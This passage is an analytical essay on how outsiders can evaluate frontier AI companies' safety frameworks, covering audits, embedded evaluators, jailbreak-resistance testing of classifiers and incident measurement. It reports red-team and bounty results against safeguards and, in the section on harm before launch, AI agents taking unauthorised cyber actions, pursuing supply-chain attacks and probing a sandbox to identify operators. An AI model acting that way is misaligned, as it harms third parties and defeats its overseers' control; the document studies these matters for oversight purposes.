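Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

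A level 1 audit is not enough to test adherence, because the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value and cannot detect a gap between its documents and its practice. A level 2 auditor reproduces some of the company's own tests and reads its decision records, which would support a finding such as "the company completed every required check before this launch".

An auditor can also draw correct conclusions about what they examined that don't hold for the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find the flagship product well controlled while staff use a riskier model internally, or find the public service closely guarded while the stored model weights are exposed. An auditor might also approve a system a week before engineers relax one of its filters.

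They suggest that each audit report state which model version and settings it covers, and that its conclusions stop applying when either changes. They also think auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. An unexplained refusal to provide a file the auditor asked for is evidence about the company, whereas an outsider who finds nothing has to write "not shown" because the company never agreed to answer outsiders' questions.

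### What outside reviewers have done so far

Anthropic and G42 had both committed to compliance reviews by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Anthropic's review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, so a risk assessment could pass the review and still be wrong.

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports examine the company's argument instead. METR reviewed the pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, looking at its methods, test results, safeguards and information about how people used the models. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at level 1. METR has also read the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

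Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, outside experts read drafts of the company's risk assessment and recommended changes. METR's analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew on private information from OpenAI about the models the company expected to build next.

These exercises used information that no outsider could have had. But they concerned particular models, and none compared a year of a company's decisions with its framework. As of the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading company's safety culture.

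### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. One of the two people said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

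A week later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material.

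Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" examined a report should find out their tier, because evaluators who need approval to publish may have findings that are never released.

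OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which specialise in studying AI models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
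4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge because each assessor gets only the access its project needs. This is a fair criticism of how the programme compares with the pledge. But selected access may be enough to check Apollo's four claims, if Apollo chooses the access or can at least say what it asked for and did not get. Apollo says its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

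The four claims don't cover whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, so Apollo could confirm all of them in a year when OpenAI skipped a required safeguard, or reject all of them in a year when it followed every rule. METR has more scope to test adherence because it is free to report on Anthropic's practices, but the right to report a breach does not mean that anyone is checking each promise.

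The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right if the job is to examine everything, but six people could trace ten launches. Their usefulness therefore depends largely on whether they choose a few questions and answer them completely. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight" that people had been asking for.

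### What staff can report, and to whom

Staff often know about a breach long before a reviewer arrives. Homewood and colleagues say they might not mention it because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry that talking to a reviewer breaks a confidentiality agreement. A whole group may also keep quiet if a successful launch would raise the value of everyone's shares. Homewood and colleagues cite a study which found that employees may be dishonest together when they share a reward.

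A reporting channel with no reports is hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. A reviewer can tell which by also running an anonymous survey and private interviews. If twelve people mention a skipped test in the survey and the channel has no record of it, the channel has failed, and the lack of other reports is weak evidence that nothing else went wrong.

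Events at OpenAI in October 2026 show that staff may be unsure what they can safely say. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

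Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right about the dismissals. Either way, colleagues who suspect that two people lost their jobs for talking to an evaluator will be careful about what they say. OpenAI would help its assessors by giving all employees a written list of what they may share with them.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Requiring confirmation is sensible, since a single employee may be mistaken. But if staff accounts were the only evidence of a breach, the public could be told only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

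California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing serious risks who report a substantial danger or a breach of the act. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The act does not protect reports to private evaluators, so an employee who talks to one has to rely on the company's own rules.

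### The company pays, chooses and redacts

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a motive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. This concern applies to Anthropic, whose first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

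A large audit firm with thousands of clients has some reason to be strict, because a scandal would hurt it more than losing one client. That reason is weaker for a small firm that depends on two or three AI companies, but specialised evaluators are the ones with the expertise. In other industries, auditors start to worry about their independence when one client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that limits at that level would be practical when there are so few frontier companies to audit.

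Changing who pays would help. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or the money could come from a levy on the whole industry. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

An evaluator that takes no money from the company still needs the company's permission to return, and may soften a report to get it. A fixed term that the company could not end early without publishing its reasons would reduce this pressure more than a change of funding alone. Personal ties should also be disclosed, such as Karnofsky's work with METR before he led Anthropic's rewrite.

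The details a company most wants to redact may be the ones that show how dangerous a model is. A description of how a filter works, for example, could help rivals and attackers but also reveal that the filter is weak. Under the new agreements, Anthropic's redactions must be narrow, and OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

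These terms address much of the objection, because readers who know that the evidence for a claim is missing can discount the claim. They still have to trust the evaluator about what was left out. A second evaluator would reduce that dependence by reading the full text and reporting only whether the redactions change the conclusion, as METR did for Anthropic's safety document.

The hardest weakness to fix is that a reviewer can confirm that staff followed a procedure but miss a bad judgement. Suppose safeguards are required only if a model gives "significant" help with a weapon, and staff wrongly decide that it does not. A reviewer who checks only the procedure will find the minutes, the dissenting comments and the signatures, and mark the promise as kept.

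A reviewer can test a company's judgement without claiming to know the right answer. This avoids the reasonable objection that a reviewer who overrules the company's experts only substitutes one opinion for another, whereas checking procedures at least gives definite answers. Independent experts could receive the same evidence as the company's staff, without the company's conclusion, and make the decision again. Suppose they disagreed with the company on four of ten borderline cases. If the company had judged the model safer than they did in two of the four and less safe in the other two, the cases are probably just difficult. If it had judged the model safer in all four, that would look more like pressure, because errors that are equally likely in both directions would all favour the company only one time in 16.

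Such a test is especially useful for frameworks with few numerical cutoffs, like Anthropic's. It could also detect the pressure Karnofsky described, which a review of only the procedure would miss.

### The Joint Commitment and the audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

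1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

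National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the voluntary accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not say what an auditor must test. The auditor is asked only whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so a company could pass with controls designed to do very little.

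Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the auditor needs no government licence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* regards this as an advantage, because licensing can be slow and rigid. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but she is right that there is a gap. The accord sets no standard for the audit, so a few weeks of testing one model would satisfy it, as would a two-year examination of the whole company.

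Enforcement is possible in principle. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. More specific promises would be easier to enforce, but the original text contains no deadlines.

The companies have since added deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same day, they are to announce a process for monitoring whether their models get into systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, so missing it would not strictly break their promise.

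All of these were "not yet due" in early December. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The agreements bring in independent evaluators, but anyone assessing them should ask whether someone is checking the controls on cyber and biological risks as well as the risk of models subverting their developers.

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 does not require them, but a large developer there must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and must say in its transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that hardly involves them can comply by reporting that accurately.

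## Measuring the safety of the systems

A company can keep every promise in its framework and still sell a model that helps someone make a weapon. To judge whether a framework improves safety, an evaluator has to measure the systems themselves, even though the catastrophe the safeguards are meant to prevent has not happened.

Evaluators can measure safety at each step that would lead to a catastrophe. For example, a company installs a filter to block help with biological weapons, and attackers try to get past it. Those who succeed receive dangerous help, some of them act on it, and in the worst case people die. The early steps are easy to measure, but the results are weak evidence about harm. Measurements of later steps are more relevant to harm, but these events are rare and often hidden. None of these measurements shows whether the company adopted its safeguards because of the framework.

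### Safeguards installed

The simplest measurement is a list of the safeguards in operation. It can reveal a serious gap, such as a model with no filter, but it treats weak and strong filters alike and may not show which products each safeguard covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models. Two of them, Sol and Terra, have new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while the model is writing it. Luna, the cheapest, has the other layers of protection but not these classifiers, so a list of "OpenAI's safeguards" would mislead a customer who uses Luna.

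A good filter can also fail because of the software around it. When outsiders tested an early version of Anthropic's filters, the filters detected one participant's dangerous answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) through after each alarm. As a result, the participant seemed to have beaten the filters completely. Evaluators should therefore ask for tests of the whole product as customers use it.

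Companies also report how well a filter does on a fixed set of examples. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of the biological examples in a deliberately difficult set and 80.6 per cent of the cyber ones. Because the set is difficult, these figures may understate how well the system does on ordinary requests. But OpenAI built the set from cases it had found or could invent, and attackers look for cases that OpenAI missed.

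### Resistance to attack

Tests with live attackers are more informative because the attackers adapt. Anthropic has published detailed results for its filters, which are separate language models called Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them. Staff write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, a model generates many examples of each, and the classifiers learn to tell them apart. One classifier checks the main model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

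Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and estimate that 183 actively took part. The participants tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any question in a dangerous field. An automated grader accepted an answer if it scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. Nine of these had answers to more than six questions, but none had answers to all ten.

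The prototype was too strict to sell, since it refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic built a more lenient version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a model with ordinary safety training and less than 5 per cent of the time once the classifiers were added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

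Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype of Anthropic's filters, but the low refusal rate comes from the later version. The results therefore don't show that a single version withstood those attacks and refused almost no legitimate requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor that uses less compute, this time with human attackers. It first runs a check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends only the suspicious conversations, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a larger classifier. The attackers had eight questions, and the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five.

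| | Prototype | Later version | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | People, for about 4,720 hours | Automated attacks | People, for about 1,736 hours |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Under 5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability; no attack answered all eight questions |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of ordinary traffic |
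| Computing cost | Not given | 23.7% more than without classifiers | 3.5% of what the previous generation of classifiers used |

The fall in refusals improves safety as well as convenience, because a company is more likely to keep a filter on if it rarely annoys customers. Some users can still face more refusals than average, though. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

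A filter's attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. Sharma and colleagues found that a sample of the human testers' prompts succeeded only about 14 per cent of the time against a model with safety training but no classifiers. The automated attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a similar model. One reason for the gap is that the researchers had removed automated attacks that failed even against an unprotected model, while many of the human testers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. An evaluator therefore cannot compare one company's 5 per cent with another's 10 per cent unless both companies' systems were tested with the same attacks.

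The number of vulnerabilities found is also too small for a precise comparison. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of classifiers, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system. At the old rate, they would have expected about four in 198,000 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The new system is probably stronger, but this test does not establish the almost fourfold improvement that the raw rates suggest.

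Failing to find a universal jailbreak also does not mean that none exists. Nobody found one for the prototype, but further testing of the more lenient generation that followed found four. Testers in the reward programme then found none for an intermediate version of the 2026 system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts broke that version with substantial effort and automated tools.

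Partial resistance may still be valuable if a weapon takes many steps to make. An attacker with a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which also allows for partial answers, to suggest that their classifiers could cut the help available by several orders of magnitude. They call the model illustrative, and it is probably too optimistic because a real attacker can ask a failed question again or look up the missing step in a textbook.

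### How long it takes experts to defeat a safeguard

Determined experts can usually defeat a system's safeguards, so a useful measure is how much work it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

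The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It also found that progress was uneven and that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. Across the models it studied, general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a more capable model is better protected.

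The institute's more recent results mostly concern cyber misuse. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and could not verify the final fix. When the institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, it defeated the cyber safeguards every time, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each attack before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

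The results for biology and cybersecurity should be read separately. Biological safeguards are among the strongest, partly because a filter can block questions about weapons with less disruption to legitimate work than in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help.

The hours of effort a tester needs also depend on what the tester can see. For GPT-5.6, the AI Security Institute knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the monitoring model's reasoning and could see immediately what the classifiers had flagged. Real attackers have none of this information, so they would probably need longer. But they can take months, and once one of them has found a method, thousands of others can copy it in minutes. Automation may also reduce the effort needed to find new methods. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal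 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Companies sometimes report how well a system resists an attack they have already fixed. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of cyber tasks before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and on none afterwards. The repair therefore worked against that attack. To learn whether the system has become harder to break in general, an evaluator needs to measure how long a new team takes to find a different attack after the repair.

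### Dangerous help that users receive

A company can check a sample of real conversations to measure how often its model gives answers it should have refused, whereas attack tests measure what could happen. OpenAI does a version of this before launch. It has the new model write a new final reply to past conversations with an older model, then labels the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

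OpenAI tested the method by using it to simulate GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real conversations. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, which is accurate enough to detect large changes in common problems. But they cover the model's output before any outer filter is applied, and they exclude users who opt out of letting OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, as someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to do.

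Sampling works poorly for the rarest and worst cases. Suppose one conversation in ten million contains serious help with a biological weapon. A random sample of a million conversations would include no such case about 90 per cent of the time. A company can improve its odds by searching conversations that its filters flag, but then it learns little about the dangerous answers that the filters missed.

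The number of requests a filter blocks does not measure how much dangerous help still gets through. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. This could mean that the filter catches more attackers, that it stops more harmless work, or that more people are attacking.

Even an accurate success rate is only half of what an evaluator needs, because total misuse also depends on how many people try. In this invented example, a company installs a stronger filter while its product becomes much more popular:

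| | Last year | This year | This year with the old filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Successful misuse | 100 | 200 | 500 |

The success rate fell by more than half, but successful misuse doubled. The company could say that its filter was much stronger and a critic could say that more people were getting dangerous help, and both would be right. The filter prevented 300 cases of misuse this year, while 200 others succeeded. Both numbers matter because the first measures the filter's effect and the second measures the remaining danger.

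OpenAI reported such a fall in its cyber jailbreak tests, where the share of requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. If real attackers succeeded at the same rates, a fivefold rise in attempts would more than cancel the gain. A company that publishes a success rate should therefore also publish an estimate of the number of attempts, even if it is rough.

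### How much difference the help makes

A dangerous answer adds to the risk only if it lets someone do what they could not have done with a search engine. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best public evidence on this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

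For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded their samples did not know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results favoured the AI group, whose members tended to get further through the tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered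 the chance of success, to 2.62.

This range matters for judging filters because a filter can remove only the help that a model would otherwise give. Suppose 50 people a year would succeed at some dangerous task with the internet alone, and the same people would all use an AI model if it had no filter. A perfect filter would bring the number of successes back to 50:

| If AI multiplies success by | Successes with an unfiltered model | Successes the filter prevents |
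|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 37 | −13 |
| 1.42 | 71 | 21 |
| 2.62 | 131 | 81 |

In the first row, the filter would do slight harm because it would keep bad advice from would-be attackers. An evaluator could know exactly how strong the filter was and still not know whether it prevented 81 successes or none.

AI seems to help novices more with planning than with laboratory work. In the AI Security Institute's study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus as people who used only the internet. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful for laboratory work than any single AI model.

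The trial is also a limited guide to the present. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. But their participants were novices, and people with more training might get more from a model. The institute also reports from its internal studies that novices who used a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task they analysed. Heavy users may be more persistent, so the institute's finding alone does not show that the model caused their success.

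A larger trial with current models would narrow the range. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund this trial, so the industry can clearly pay for such work. Yet none of the nine companies in the July AI Safety Index had run such a trial on its current flagship model.

### Incidents

An incident is a known case in which a system did something dangerous or someone misused it. Individual incidents are valuable evidence because they reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Counts of incidents are much less reliable, mainly because they depend on how hard people look for them.

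Suppose a company has 200 serious misuse cases in a year and detects 10 per cent of them, so it reports 20. The next year, it improves both its filters and its monitoring. The number of cases falls to 100, but the company now detects half of them and reports 50. Anyone comparing the two reports would conclude that safety had become much worse, even though the number of cases had halved.

An evaluator can partly correct for this by estimating the share of cases that the company detects. For example, a trusted team could stage 100 misuse attempts without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff catch 60, the detection rate is about 60 per cent for attempts of that kind, though real attackers may be better at hiding.

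Another way to estimate the total number of cases is to compare two independent searches. Suppose the company's monitoring system finds 40 cases, outside investigators find 30, and 12 cases appear in both lists. The company found 12 of the investigators' 30 cases, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all cases, there are about 100 in total. If both searches tend to find the same obvious cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

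The definition of an incident also has to stay the same. If a company starts counting failed attempts, its total will rise even if the system is no more dangerous. Evaluators should therefore ask how many incidents occurred at each level of severity, how each incident was discovered and how much people used the system during the period.

### Harm

The safeguards exist to prevent deaths, injuries and losses, so these are in principle the most relevant measure. For common harms such as fraud, an evaluator may be able to compare rates before and after a company adds a safeguard. Catastrophes are too rare to compare this way, and even one would be hard to interpret, because it could happen under a framework that had greatly reduced the risk.

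Harm is also hard to attribute to one company. If one company's filter stops an attacker, the attacker may turn to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without filters. The filter would then make the company's systems safer without making the public safer.

This weakens the case for judging a company by total harm, but strong filters can still be useful. The AI Security Institute argues that defences on the most capable systems can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. The value of the delay depends on how they use that time and how far weaker models lag behind. An evaluator should therefore check what an attacker could already do with the least protected alternative.

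### Harm before launch

The misuse measures above start from what users do, but an AI system can also cause harm while its developers or evaluators are still training or testing it. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means reaching others' systems by tampering with software they rely on. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

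Neither case involved a customer, so filters on a public product would not have prevented them, and a safety measure that counted only dangerous answers to users would have missed them. Safety frameworks require companies to test for dangerous abilities, but a test realistic enough to reveal an ability may also give the model a chance to use it on someone.

Any assessment of a company's safety should therefore include how well the company contains its models during tests. Evaluators can ask which outside systems a model could reach during a test, whether someone was watching and how quickly they could have stopped it. They should also ask how many tests the company ran, since two escapes in 100 tests are more worrying than two in 100,000.

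Near misses give some warning of harm. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Nobody reported any harm, but the incident showed that the sandbox was leaking information.

Simulations can measure the same danger without exposing anyone to it. In September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such results let evaluators compare models before an accident happens. They do not show how often attacks would occur in ordinary use, because the simulated situations may be unusual and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

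## Finding out whether the framework caused the improvement

A framework may have contributed nothing even if attackers break the company's filters far less often than they did two years ago, when the company published it. Over the same two years, legislators passed safety laws, business customers started asking about misuse, and the company grew, which made a scandal more expensive. Techniques also improved. The filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested in 2026 need a small fraction of the computing that the previous generation used, so even a company that cared mainly about cost would be more willing to install them.

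To measure a framework's effect on safety, an evaluator has to estimate what the company would have done without it. It helps to specify whether "without it" means having no such rule at all or only having no published one. If the company would otherwise have had a private rule requiring the same filters as the framework, publishing the rule made no difference, even though having one did.

### Comparing companies with and without frameworks

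The obvious approach is to look at companies that felt the same pressures but had no framework. In this invented example, testers attack both groups' systems before and after the first group adopts frameworks:

| Share of attacks that succeed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a framework | 80% | 20% | −60 points |
| Companies without one | 80% | 50% | −30 points |

The adopters improved by 60 points, while the other companies improved by 30 points without a framework. Laws, customers and better techniques probably produced about 30 points of the adopters' improvement too, so the estimated effect of the frameworks is 60 − 30 = 30 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without frameworks, the adopters would have improved as much as the others.

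That assumption is hard to defend for AI companies. **Adopters may have been more careful to begin with.** If their managers worried more about misuse and would have cut the success rate to 35 per cent without the frameworks, the frameworks account for only 15 percentage points of the drop. The equal starting rates of 80 per cent don't rule this out, because the adopters could already have been planning stronger filters.

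A series of measurements from before the frameworks were adopted would show whether the adopters were already improving faster. Few such measurements exist. Xander Davies, who leads attack tests at the UK AI Security Institute, said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team had been running these tests with most of the leading companies for two years, so its records begin at about the same time as the first frameworks.

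**Companies without frameworks may copy those that have them.** Suppose both groups' rates would have been 65 per cent if nobody had written a framework. The frameworks then lowered the adopters' rate by 45 points, but the estimate is only 30 because copying lowered the comparison group's rate too. However, the estimate will be too high if the adopters were already more careful than the other companies. An evaluator who suspects both problems cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

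**There are also very few companies to compare.** Only about a dozen have frameworks. If frameworks had no effect, a comparison of three adopters with three similar companies that have none would still put the adopters in the top three places for improvement one time in 20, by luck. If one adopter slipped to fourth, the chance of a result at least that favourable would be one in ten, so one company's bad year could change the conclusion.

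Finding three similar companies would be difficult anyway, because the largest American developers all have frameworks. Developers without one may differ in ways that matter more, such as letting anyone download their models. Davies's institute has found such models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, so a comparison that mixed the two could mostly measure the effect of releasing the weights. New laws will make the problem worse by requiring every large developer to have a framework.

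### Comparing risks within one company

An evaluator can compare how well a company protects against a risk its framework covers with how well it protects against one the framework omits, rather than comparing different companies. The managers, budget and underlying model are the same for both risks, so none of these alone can explain a difference in protection.

Davies's team needed about five hours to break an unnamed model's safeguards against a narrow category of biological misuse, and about ten minutes to break them for other harmful requests. He attributes the gap to companies' dedicated investment in a few kinds of misuse. This is good evidence that targeted effort works, but weaker evidence that frameworks do, since a company might concentrate on biological weapons even without a framework because they could kill the most people.

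Biology may also be easier to defend, as the AI Security Institute points out. One way to allow for this is to measure the same two risks at a company whose framework covers neither of them, or that has no framework. Again with invented numbers:

| Fall in attack success | Biological misuse | Fraud | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose framework covers only biology | 60 points | 20 points | 40 points |
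| Company with no framework | 30 points | 10 points | 20 points |

The second company also made 20 points more progress on biology, so 20 points of the 40-point gap probably reflect the nature of the risk and the general worry about it. The remaining 20 points are a better estimate of the framework's effect than the full 40.

An evaluator who compares risks that frameworks cover with risks they omit needs to choose the risks carefully. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Only a minority cover risks such as child sexual exploitation or unlawful discrimination at scale. Child sexual exploitation would be a poor comparison for biological weapons, because companies already have strong legal reasons to prevent it. Harmful manipulation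 may be better, since several companies added it to their frameworks only in 2025. The evaluator could test whether those companies' safeguards against manipulation then improved faster than the safeguards of companies that left it out.

Evaluators can also study what happens after a company removes a risk from its framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks in February 2026. If safeguards in those areas weakened afterwards, this would suggest that the frameworks had been keeping them in place. If the safeguards stayed the same, the company may have had other reasons to keep them, or just no reason to remove what it had already built.

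Comparing covered and uncovered risks within a company can also make a framework look more useful than it is. If the company moved engineers from fraud to biology to meet its commitments, fraud protection would be worse than if they had stayed. That loss would widen the gap between the two areas and could be mistaken for a benefit of the framework. An evaluator should ask where the staff and money came from, and subtract any loss in the uncovered area from the gain in the covered one.

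### Using the timing of safeguards

If a framework drives a company's decisions, the company should add safeguards when a model approaches a capability threshold, apply them to that model and not to weaker ones, and delay the launch if they are not ready. A delayed launch is the most persuasive of these signs because it costs the company money.

Anthropic's stronger biological safeguards fit part of the pattern we would expect if its framework had caused them. The company switched them on as its models neared the threshold, in the month it released Claude Opus 4, and applied them only to the relevant models. The date also makes some other explanations less likely. California's law could not have required the safeguards because it was not yet in force, although a company might have acted early because it expected such a law.

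A worried company would install filters when its models became dangerous even if it had no framework. To tell whether the framework or the danger led to a precaution, an evaluator needs a case where the framework required something different from what the company would have done about the danger anyway. For example, a company might delay a launch to meet a requirement that its own staff thought unnecessary for that model.

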